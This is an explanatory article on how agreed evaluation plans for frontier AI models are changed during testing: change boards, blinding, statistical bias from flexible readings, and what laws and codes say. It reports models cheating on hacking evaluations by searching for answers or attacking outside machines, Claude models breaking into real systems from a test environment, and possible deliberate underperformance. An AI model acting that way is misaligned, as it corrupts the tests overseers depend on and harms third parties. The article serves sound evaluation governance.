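# Changing an agreed evaluation plan for a frontier AI model: who decides, how fast and on what record

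## What an evaluation plan fixes and why it gets changed

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers decide when to release them and often let outsiders test them first. A testing institute is an outside body, governmental or private, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The developer and the institute may agree beforehand on an evaluation plan, a document that records which tests the institute will run, on which version of the model, and how they will interpret the results. The testing window runs from the institute's first access to the model until its findings are due. It often lasts only days or weeks, so a plan that goes wrong has to change while the tests are running.

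The AI Security Institute wants to know what the model can do, and wants others to be able to trust the answer. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work, puts an independent check on companies' claims first in its list of benefits. The institute declined to certify models as safe because it thought the science was too young for anyone to do so. Developers want some of the same things. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three uses for outside assessors: checking the company's own tests, testing by different methods, and supplying expertise that the company lacks. Developers can want a sound test as sincerely as the institute does, but they also have a product waiting to be released. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists their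 concerns about outside testing: leaks of trade secrets, demands on staff time, and delays to the release.

### The parts of a plan

Suppose a developer and an institute agree to test a new model's hacking ability. The case is invented and the numbers are round.

| Part of the plan | What the two parties agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | Working alone, the model cannot take over a small company network with ordinary defences |
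| Checkpoint | The version saved on the day before testing starts |
| Safeguards | Filters off; the model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests |
| Harness | The institute's own, with standard hacking tools and no open internet |
| Tasks and attempts | 20 simulated networks, 10 attempts at each |
| Scoring | A network counts as solved if at least one attempt finds a hidden string of characters by permitted means |
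| Threshold | The claim fails if the model solves a quarter of the networks (5 of 20) or more |
| Dates | Four weeks of access; findings due on day 28; release on day 35 |
| Publication | A summary on release day, without details that would help attackers |

Everything else in the plan serves the claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from a danger, such as a model that helps a technical non-expert break into critical infrastructure, and works down to "proxy tasks", which are tests that stand in for the danger and that a tester can run. The template was meant for arguing that a model is too weak to give such help. That suited the models of 2024, but hacking ability has risen fast since, so the invented plan sets a higher bar.

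A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Developers may keep training a model until shortly before release, so "the new model" doesn't specify which version is being tested. The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records what it does. The harness belongs in the plan because a poor one can make a strong model look weak.

Safeguards include the model's own training to refuse and separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous prompts or answers. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while a test with them off comes closer to showing what the model can do. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), asks testers to record and justify which setting they used. The guide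 is for simpler automated tests than this one, but the network expects many of its practices to carry over.

The number of attempts changes what the score means. If a model breaks into a network once in ten tries on average, a single attempt will usually fail, but ten independent attempts will produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Going from one attempt to ten could therefore put a model over the threshold even though the model hasn't changed. The threshold also needs a basis outside the test, and Goemans and colleagues would set it by measuring how people of known skill do on the same tasks.

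### Why the parties agree it early

The results of such a test usually feed a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The method was formally introduced in British nuclear regulation in 1965. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case holds. The developer cannot show directly that its model is harmless in the world, so it shows that the model fails certain tasks and argues that the tasks and conditions are close enough to real ones. Goemans and colleagues call this step substitution, and most rows of the table above are conditions on it. If the institute swaps tasks halfway through, it will still produce a score, but the argument from the score to the claim may no longer hold.

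Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI safety cases start far too late. They point out that aerospace engineers build the case from the first design decisions onward, and the final tests are one part of it. AI researchers have mostly written theirs about the finished model at release. If they are right, even a perfect evaluation plan provides less assurance of safety than developers tend to assume.

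Within those limits, early agreement has two advantages. First, it leaves time to fix the tests, and the Frontier Model Forum finds that reviews of test design help most while the design can still change. Second, it makes it harder to choose tasks for the result they will give. Goemans and colleagues note that commercial pressure could lead testers to pick tasks that the model does badly on, which is more difficult before anyone has seen the model try them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, gives full credit only to reports that state whether the testers had registered in advance which results would change their conclusion. The stated aim is to prevent "goal-post shifting".

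Testers can commit to a plan very early. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers fixed their datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds on March 25, 2026, then applied them to six models that did not yet exist. The plan for a hacking test is harder to fix in advance, because testers often have to adjust prompts and tools to a model before it shows its full ability. The international network accepts such adjustments if testers record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for registering evaluations in advance, likewise describes the plan as "not carved in stone". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format, includes a question about which deviations the plan allows. An early plan gives everyone something to measure a change against. A change begins as a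 change request, which is a written proposal to depart from the plan. It ends as an entry in the change log, the dated record of every request, its reasons, the decision and who made it.

### What forces a change

Training may continue after testing has begun, so halfway through the testing window the developer may have a new checkpoint and ask the institute to switch to it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a good deal in the 20 business days before release, perhaps leaving the tested version too different from the released one. The developer knows about the changes first and can gain either way, because switching to the new checkpoint may discard two weeks of unwelcome results, while keeping the old one may leave the findings attached to a model that nobody will use.

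The institute finds faulty tasks more often than developers do, because its staff built the tasks and read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each attempt. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it. But developers read transcripts too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's own review found that Claude models working in or with a third party's test environment had reached the internet and broken into real systems. Who gains from a repair depends on the fault. A developer claiming that its model is weak benefits from an impossible task, which lowers the score, but will want to remove a task that gives away its answer, which raises the score.

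A model may also exploit the test by reaching the answer in a way the rules forbid. Every model that the AI Security Institute examined for this behaviour attempted it some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. CAISI had seen a milder form in older models, and its parent body, NIST, shows GPT-5 finding a published write-up of a challenge and submitting the answer from it. The institute will normally notice first, by going through transcripts. The developer gains when the institute strikes out successes achieved by cheating, because the measured ability falls. The institute gets a more credible score but has to spend days checking. The AI Security Institute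 reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

When a model refuses tasks, the interests reverse, because the institute gains from a change to the plan and the developer gains if nothing changes. A refusal to attempt a hacking task doesn't show whether the model could do it. Suppose the model in the example refuses to start on 8 of the 20 networks and solves 4 of the other 12. If the institute counts refusals as failures, the score is 20% and the developer's claim survives. If it leaves those networks out, the score is 33% and the claim fails. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers decide in advance how to treat refusals, because the choice can change a result substantially and is easy to tune afterwards. The institute sees the refusals in its transcripts, though the developer may well have expected them. The institute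 would benefit most obviously from access to a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training to refuse.

Unexpected results can also prompt changes to the plan. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, went well beyond that trend. The institute usually sees such a jump first because it runs the test, unless the developer's own tests have already shown it. If a score is unexpectedly high, the developer has reason to ask for a recheck and the institute has reason to ask for deeper tests. If a score is unexpectedly low, the institute has reason to try harder to draw the ability out, while the developer would be happy to stop.

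The developer controls the release date, so it always knows first when the date changes. An earlier release may help the company against a competitor, but it leaves less time for the remaining tests. Charnock and colleagues observe that testers with three weeks or less usually have no time to re-run failed tests or adapt their methods. A later release gives the institute more time, although its staff may already be committed to testing another model in the following weeks.

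Finally, a test can become unsafe to run. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, its security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a hacking test, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. Whoever hosts the test is best placed to notice a problem, but either party can stop the testing. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents it had disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Everyone benefits from stopping an unsafe test, but their interests differ over what happens next. A developer that releases on schedule with the test unfinished has avoided a possible bad result, and an institute whose own set-up was partly to blame may prefer a narrower test when testing restarts.

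### Changing the plan and changing the model

Unlike repairing a faulty task, which changes the plan, further training changes the model. The developer needs nobody's consent to alter its own model, and often it should. The AI Security Institute lists as one benefit of outside testing that developers strengthen their safeguards after learning of an attack that works. But the developer cannot decide alone to apply the old results to the new version, or to switch the institute to a checkpoint that the plan does not name. A change to the model therefore tends to lead to a change request, and the log should have an entry for each.

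The case is less clear when the developer leaves the trained model alone but changes a filter, the standing instructions that the model receives, or the servers that run it. The international network warns that a provider's settings can degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. Among other remedies, it recommends that testers give the evaluation a version number, which goes up with each redesign, addition or bug fix, and store the model version, provider, code and settings with every run. Then, if the score rises from 3 networks to 6, a reader can check whether the model improved or the institute repaired three broken networks.

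### Three ways to decide a change request

A change board is a standing group with members from both parties that approves or refuses change requests. If the institute found that three of its networks had no solution, its staff would write a request describing the fault, the proposed repair and the number of days it would take. The board would decide, and the request, reasons and decision would go into the change log. The board's terms must also set the default on silence, which is whether a request counts as approved, counts as refused or goes to someone more senior if the reviewer misses the deadline.

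An independent monitor is a person or committee belonging to neither party. The monitor sees the results and either advises on changes or rules on them, depending on the powers the parties grant. The people who write a request can then stay results-blind, meaning they have not seen the results the change would affect. In the case of the three broken networks, an engineer could describe the fault without knowing the score, and the monitor, who had seen it, would consider the repair.

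A pre-agreed decision rule is a clause, written before testing, that sets what the parties will do if a stated event occurs. For example, they might agree that if two engineers separately confirm that a network has no solution, the institute will drop it and report the score with and without it. In its early account, the AI Security Institute described a larger rule of this kind, which it was piloting. Under that rule, automated tests come first and take a few days. If they turn up something concerning or surprising, one to two weeks of partly manual testing follow. A large jump in ability leads to several weeks of expert work.

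## In theory: how a change can bias a result or use up the testing time

A change board, an independent monitor or a pre-agreed rule may let through a change that someone wanted because of the scores, which biases the result. The decision may also take so long that the institute runs out of days to test. Careful review reduces the bias but adds to the delay, so whoever designs the process has to decide how much of each to accept.

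### How choice produces false reassurance

Suppose that the model in the invented hacking test really is strong enough to defeat the developer's claim, and that luck alone would still put its score below the threshold 5% of the time. Call that chance a. Suppose also that there are k defensible ways to read the results, and that someone who has seen them all may choose one. A single reading gives the correct warning with probability 1 − a. If the readings are independent, all of them give it with probability (1 − a)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is wrongly reassuring is

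1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

With a = 5% and k = 5, this comes to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A test that would have missed one dangerous model in 20 can now miss more than one in five if the chooser wants the model to pass.

People can bias a result through their choices without being dishonest. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed that ordinary flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data pushes the rate of false findings far above the 5% that psychologists nominally accept. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* points out that such choices multiply in tests of AI models. The institute may keep or drop a suspect network, count refusals as failures or leave them out, and count or exclude a success that may have been cheating. Those three yes-or-no choices give eight ways to analyse the results. If the eight analyses were independent, each with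 a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one would be 34%.

Readings of the same runs usually overlap, though, and correlation lowers the figure. If all five readings always agreed, choosing among them would change nothing and the chance would stay at 5%. The chance is highest, at 25%, when no two readings are ever wrong together, so independence is already close to the worst case. A table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* puts the figure at 14% for researchers who check a growing set of patients five times, each time at the 5% level. The checks are correlated because each one includes the patients from the earlier ones. *Big little lies* simulates researchers who measure ten outcomes and report whichever looks significant. They reach a false finding about 40% of the time when the outcomes are uncorrelated, and less often as the correlation rises. Larger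 samples did not help, since a significance test holds a at 5% whatever the sample size. In the hacking test, however, adding networks lowers a, because a strong model becomes less likely to fall below the threshold by luck.

Some readings reassure because they are lenient rather than by chance, so a is not 5% for every reading. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks: 45.9% with one harness and 55.4% with another. A gap that large can decide whether a model crosses a threshold, and more attempts won't remove it. If one lenient reading reassures half the time, the chance that at least one of the available readings reassures is at least half.

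Selective reporting may do little harm to the overall reliability of findings and still let through several times as many dangerous models. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* calculates that when most of the effects researchers look for are real, selective reporting only modestly reduces how often results replicate. Something similar holds for models. If 90 models in 100 are below the threshold and the test clears all of them, choosing among five independent readings instead of using one raises the average number of dangerous models cleared from 0.5 to 2.3. Nearly all the reassuring findings would still be correct, but the institute would miss more than four times as many of the ten models the test is meant to catch.

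### Knowledge matters more than the date

A change to an evaluation plan can bias the result if it is influenced by results already seen, whether it comes on day 2 or day 20. Evans (2007) writes in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation* that the main question about changing a clinical trial is whether the decision is independent of the data so far. The Post-CABG trial compared two lipid-lowering treatments in heart bypass patients. Its designers deliberately began without a primary endpoint, the outcome that decides the trial. No patient would have the second artery scan until five years after joining, so the team could choose the endpoint late without knowing anything that would bias the choice. A plan registered before the official tests can still be biased. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* points out that anyone can run a released model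 at any time. A researcher can try out settings in private, find one that gives the desired answer, and only then register it as the plan.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a general version of this. Provided that the noise is not too extreme,

average bias ≤ σ√(2I)

Here σ is the scale of the noise in each reading, and I is the mutual information between the choice and the results, which measures how far the choice depends on that noise. Someone who chooses without knowing the results has I = 0 and adds no bias, whether on day 2 or day 20. Always taking the lowest of five independent, equally noisy readings gives I = ln 5, or about 1.6, so the bias is at most 1.8σ. If σ is one network, this could understate the score by up to 1.8 networks on average, in a test where the threshold is 5.

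*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a good reviewer would catch a biased request whoever wrote it. The researchers gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for instance about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses and then reported one of the hundred. In the first round, before the agents had any results to react to, the two groups got nearly identical answers. The gap widened over later rounds, and again when the agents chose which analysis to report. Yet an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and in a sample of 40 reports, a majority of the human experts passed 78%.

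Like each of those reports, a change request can be defensible on its own, so both the proposer and the reviewer should be blind to the results. The FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Medical Device Clinical Studies*, guidance from the US medicines and devices regulator, states that people who have seen a trial's outcomes by treatment group should neither propose changes nor advise on them. Evans adds that even a general impression of how a trial is going can sway a decision. This is difficult for a testing institute because the staff most likely to find a broken network are those who read the transcripts, and they also see what the model solved. They can describe the fault to a colleague without mentioning the score.

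Clinical trials can change an endpoint using results pooled across the treatment groups, an option that AI tests mostly lack. The organisers of ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart trial, changed its primary endpoint 11 months before the expected finish. The original protocol let an independent panel do this if the pooled number of events was low. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* objects that such changes often appear to favour the treatment. In the panel's defence, a pooled total doesn't directly show which group is doing better, although Evans thinks it can give a hint. A hacking test of one model has no comparison group, so anyone who sees the running total sees the result. The FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) likewise counts any look at the accumulating data in a single-group trial as a look at the comparison.

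The decision itself can also reveal results. The FDA warns that people who know the rule for enlarging a trial can work out the interim result from the new size. Similarly, if an institute has agreed to bring in experts for several weeks only after a large jump in ability, the developer can infer roughly what the score was when the experts arrive.

### Why a developer is hard to blind

The developer has the model before the institute does and probably has its own hacking tests, so its engineers may be able to predict the institute's scores without ever seeing them. Their own runs will show which conditions produce low scores, though not which networks the model solved by luck in the institute's runs. If the model often refuses, for example, an engineer could propose counting refusals as failures. The score would be just as low on a second run, because the developer has picked a more lenient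 test. The bound from Russo and Zou covers only luck, so it gives no protection here.

Committing to the plan before the model exists reduces bias somewhat. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, settings that produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next in about 73% of cases. The rest carried over, and that share would probably be higher for a developer testing successive checkpoints of one model, since the checkpoints resemble each other. Keeping the tasks private also helps, unless the developer's own tasks are close to them.

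The institute can hardly check what the developer's staff have seen. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. A company could have someone outside its testing team write the requests, but the institute would have to trust that this person had not seen the results. The FDA accepts that a change to a clinical trial does no statistical harm if only outside information prompted it, but finds it very hard to establish that nothing else did unless the sponsor is completely blind to the comparative results. It is safer to assume that the developer knows roughly what the results are, and to have someone outside the company who has not seen them review its requests.

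### What approval costs in time

Review takes time even when everyone acts in good faith. If testing stops while a request is pending, and requests come one after another, then

time lost = number of changes × share needing review × turnaround

Eight changes, half of which need a review lasting a day and a half, would use up six days of a 28-day window.

Testing rarely stops altogether while a request is pending. If three networks are broken, the institute can carry on with the other 17, and it loses little time unless the request is still open when those are finished. A request to switch checkpoints puts more time at risk, because every run on the old version may turn out to be wasted. Requests can also be reviewed in parallel, so four that arrive together and go to different reviewers take a day and a half in total.

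Other departures from the formula make the loss larger. Requests may bunch in the last week, when reviewers are busiest. Difficult requests are the most likely to need review and take the longest to review, so the average turnaround for simple ones is a poor guide. A refused request may be revised and have to wait again, and after an approval the institute still has to rerun the tests. The turnaround can also affect how many changes staff request, because those who expect a long wait may put up with a fault or repair it without telling anyone.

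The share needing review is the easiest term to reduce. Under the rules the FDA describes for medical devices, a company may make certain changes and notify the agency within five days afterwards, and report others in its annual report. An institute could similarly restart a crashed server and report it afterwards. If it decided how to count refusals without prior review, it would save a day or two but add an unreviewed choice to k.

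### Who gains from a veto, a casting vote or silence

A developer may want a low score, an early release or both. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) notes that regulators increasingly use capability thresholds to trigger extra scrutiny. The paper is concerned that a model might underperform on purpose to stay below them, but a developer has the same reason to be content with a low score. The institute may want more tests, since any of them could reveal something. Where access is voluntary, it may also agree to requests it dislikes because it hopes to test the next model.

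Who gains from stalling depends mainly on whether the release waits for the findings. In the invented plan, the model is released on day 35 however much testing remains, so a lost day reduces the institute's testing without harming the developer. If the developer had promised to hold the model until the institute finished, a lost day would postpone the launch. The institute could then delay answering a request until it got something in return.

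If each side has a veto, the original plan stands until both agree to change it, so the side that the plan favours can win by doing nothing. Suppose three networks turn out to be impossible and the model has solved 4 of the 20. If the institute repairs them and the model solves just one, the score reaches 5 and the claim fails. The developer can prevent this without refusing the repair, by asking reasonable questions about it until day 28. The institute's veto over a new checkpoint is weaker, because the developer may release the new version even if the institute declines to switch to it. Blinding weakens the motive to block a change when neither side can tell whom the change favours. It doesn't help with the impossible networks, because everyone knows that repairing them can only raise the score.

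A casting vote gives one person the final word when a board is tied. If that person works for the developer, the company can approve its own requests and refuse the institute's, and the institute can only argue and record its objection in the change log. If the institute holds the vote, the developer can't block a repair, but the institute may add tests freely or, if it fears losing its access, hardly use the vote. An outsider has less reason to favour either side, as long as neither party alone chooses and pays them. Stalling then gains only as many days as the outsider takes to decide. But a casting vote can be used only after the board has met and tied, so if the board can't act without members from both sides, either party can still stall by staying away.

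The default rule for when a party doesn't respond to a requested change determines what that party can achieve by not taking part. The following examples show how this works for two of the most common requests when the release date is fixed.

| Default on silence | Institute asks to repair impossible networks; developer is silent | Developer asks to switch checkpoint; institute is silent |
|---|---|---|
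| Approval | The repair goes ahead, and the developer gains nothing by stalling | The switch goes ahead, and the developer gains by asking when the institute is busiest |
| Refusal | The faulty networks stay in the score, and the developer gains by stalling | The institute keeps its existing results, perhaps for a model that nobody will use |
| Referral upward | The developer gains the extra days | The institute goes on testing a version that it may have to abandon |

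Treating silence as approval does least harm when the institute can undo the change, for example by reporting scores with and without a repair, but it is a bad default for requests that would discard results. Treating silence as refusal protects the results already collected but favors whichever side prefers the current plan. Referring the request to senior people works only if they also have a deadline, and they are more likely than the original reviewers to know the scores and launch plans, which could bias their decision. The parties could remove most of the gain from stalling by extending the testing window and delaying the release by a day for each day the developer is late, though only the developer can commit to delaying the release.

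## Written rules: what laws, standards and agreements say about changes

How far either side can stall, veto or ignore a change request depends on their agreement and the law. Public rules on AI testing now cover in some detail how a developer may change its framework, the standing document that describes how it assesses and limits the dangers of all its models, but they barely cover changes to the evaluation plan for a single model. In the invented case, the developer might promise in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that can take over a company network. The evaluation plan lists the 20 networks on which the institute will test whether this model can.

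### Changing a company's framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. If the developer makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, according to the statute on Counsel Stack (2025). The National Law Review lists the framework duties among those already in effect. The law doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change must be published.

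The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign it must attach a changelog to every update of their framework, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why they changed it. Within five business days of confirming an update, they must give the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, unredacted access to the updated framework. This deadline is shorter than California's and also applies to small changes. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

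An update is "confirmed" under the Code once it has the approvals that the company's procedures require. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can therefore choose their own approvers, as long as the framework describes the process. Neither the Code nor SB 53 gives an outside testing institute a vote or advance notice. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework with headings for update triggers and a changelog. Both documents deal with a company's standing rules.

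A framework change can still alter what a test means. Suppose the hacking plan took its threshold of 5 networks from the developer's framework, and on day 6 the developer raises the framework's threshold to 10. The evaluation plan still has the old number, but the company will now base its release decision on the new one. The model comes out on day 35, but SB 53 gives the company until day 36 to publish and justify the change. Under the Code, the AI Office would have the new framework by about day 13. Neither rule requires anyone to tell the institute. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, but a company that has loosened its framework can truthfully report that it complied.

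The same law could make a change procedure binding. It requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to comply with what it writes. If the framework included a procedure for changing outside tests, with deadlines and a rule for what happens if a party doesn't reply, California law would require the developer to follow it. Nothing requires the developer to include one, though, and its lawyers may well prefer vague wording to a promise the state can enforce.

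### Who may change the tests

The US government alone controls its classified AI tests. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for the hacking ability of AI models. Maintaining a benchmark will involve changing it, but the order contains no procedure for changes. The order also directs the agencies to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials.

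That wording could refer to the threshold or to the verdict on a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one official then sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. It concedes that this would take extra time, which could be a problem when the government has the model for a month at most.

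Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to seek a change that favours it, because the developer knows neither the tasks nor the threshold. The order also gives developers no right to request changes. But the agencies can revise the benchmark after seeing a score, and nobody outside the government would find out, since developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate".

The order also called for a voluntary framework, here an arrangement between government and industry rather than a company document like those above, under which developers would give the government early access to their models. On August 3, 2026, the White House said the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In September, a coalition from left and right was asking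 for its publication, and mainly large companies had read it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House still hadn't released it. If the framework contains rules for changing a test, smaller competitors of the companies that have read it don't know them.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The agreements provide for testing before release, and CAISI adds that developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none. According to the announcement, the agreements have the "flexibility" to respond quickly to advances in AI. That could include the freedom to change tests partway through, but the announcement gives no terms.

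Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate White House accord in September 2026 and accepted deadlines for it in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), by December 31 each is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety, and by January 31, 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its technical safety controls. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the published deadlines concerns changes to a test. A company could make its auditor an independent monitor, but the December list doesn't require this.

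In Europe, the developer is responsible for ensuring that tests are good. Under the Code, independent external evaluators must test a model unless it is no riskier than one already assessed, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Testing teams should have time to "adapt" and "debug" their tests, and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that might make a model look weaker than it is. The drafters evidently expected tests to change while they were running, but they included no rule on who approves the changes. That passage also mentions bugs that lower a score but not tasks that leak their answers. For a safety test, this is the better way to err, because overestimating a model's ability is less dangerous than underestimating it.

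Some evaluators have claimed control over their tests. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testing organisations, issued a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, says that under AEF-1 it decides on the methods, controls the analysis and writes up the evidence in its public reports. It also reserves the right to modify or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate.

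In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have similar freedom to choose methods and to adjust an audit's scope as issues emerge. This would stop a developer from blocking the repair of a broken task. But an evaluator who has seen the results can make a biased change, and SecureBio's principles do not call for a reviewer who hasn't seen them.

### What the developer may see

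The Code helps keep developers blind to the results of external tests. It bars them from undermining a test by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of its runs without the evaluators' express permission. Evaluators would struggle to check compliance, because the model usually runs on the developer's own servers, but the rule gives an institute grounds to refuse a change request that plainly draws on its transcripts.

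SecureBio relies less on the developer's good behaviour. It reports performance only as summary statistics, so that companies can't identify particular tasks and train for them. It also keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody outside, and checks for mismatches between scores on those tasks and scores on the others. In the hacking test, a developer given only summary statistics couldn't see which networks its model solved, but could still tell whether the model was close to the threshold.

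### How long testing lasts and which version it covers

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for testing most systemic risks. The invented plan allows exactly that, four weeks, so a review that stops testing for six days would leave fewer than 20 days for testing. The Code doesn't address whether days spent waiting for a decision on a change request count as testing time. It also leaves room for shorter tests, because the 20 days are only an example. Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice, and they report that evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks.

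Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, so the American maximum is about the same as Europe's suggested minimum. The order does not provide for extending access if a test breaks down. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks, and that developers may decline to take part.

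The Code covers new checkpoints more fully, but mostly after release. Developers who sign it must send the AI Office a Model Report on a model's risks and the evidence about them. They must update the report if further training materially changes what the model can do, and if they deliberately change a model, they must finish reassessing it before they put the new version on the market. These rules apply once a report exists, and the first report comes at release, so the rules don't settle what happens when the developer offers the institute a new checkpoint on day 14 of a pre-release test. However, the first report must describe the versions that the developer will release and how scores compare across versions, so a reader at the AI Office could at least notice that the institute had tested a version other than those being released.

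An evaluation plan could borrow another part of the Code to decide whether results from one checkpoint carry over to the next. The Code lets a developer skip external testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin, and have no known difference that would materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The Code leaves this judgement to the developer, and a company with a launch date has a reason to decide that nothing important has changed. A plan could give the judgement to the institute instead.

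### Who hears about a change, and with what reasons

The Code requires a changelog for Model Reports as well as frameworks, but a report's changelog records updates to the report, not changes to a test, and the first version has no updates to record. If the institute drops three broken networks on day 10, the developer can file a report on day 35 that accurately describes a test of 17 networks and omits the other three. The report must include all relevant results and explain how the testers ran and scored each test, but it has no required entry for departures from the plan.

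Developers must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and provide them to the AI Office on request. Dropping three networks from a test that decides a release would seem to count as one. However, the Code lets developers compile this information when the office asks, so they don't have to keep a single record as they go. A list compiled months later is weaker evidence than a dated change log, because whoever compiles it already knows how the test turned out.

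The Code's fastest deadlines apply to actual harm. If a model under test caused a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer would have five days from learning of its model's involvement to send a first report covering the chain of events and the developer's response. It would have two days if the model caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The drafters were evidently willing to set deadlines short enough to matter in a four-week test, but they set none for repairing tasks or switching checkpoints.

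SB 53 requires less detail about individual tests. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far third-party evaluators took part. It could comply by naming the institute and summarising the findings, without mentioning any change to the plan. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the redactions as far as the reasons for redacting allow and keep the full text for five years.

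The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the fullest instructions on recording reasons for changes, in a non-binding guide. Under the guide, testers should record what they changed, why and with what effect, and list the settings they tried and discarded. When they find a fault, they should assess whether to re-run the affected part of the test. The network also recommends preregistration, in which it includes approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before work on the model begins. It doesn't specify who should approve the plan or later changes to it, and it sets no time limits.

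The guide also recommends that testers adjust their prompts and settings on one set of tasks and take the final score from another, which they don't look at while adjusting. This would reduce the number of changes that need approval. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and 20 to 30% for the score. With only 20 networks, that would leave 4 to 6 for the score, and a single network would move it by 17 to 25 percentage points. An institute with few tasks would do better to build some extra networks for practice, in the months before the testing window opens because realistic networks take time to build.

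SecureBio promises to tell readers which tests it ran, the tools, settings and model versions it used, and the period of access. It publishes errata if it discovers mistakes or changes its opinion. It also keeps a time-stamped changelog of its general principles, but those principles don't commit it to listing the changes it made during a particular test or to telling the developer about them by any deadline.

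### What private contracts may contain

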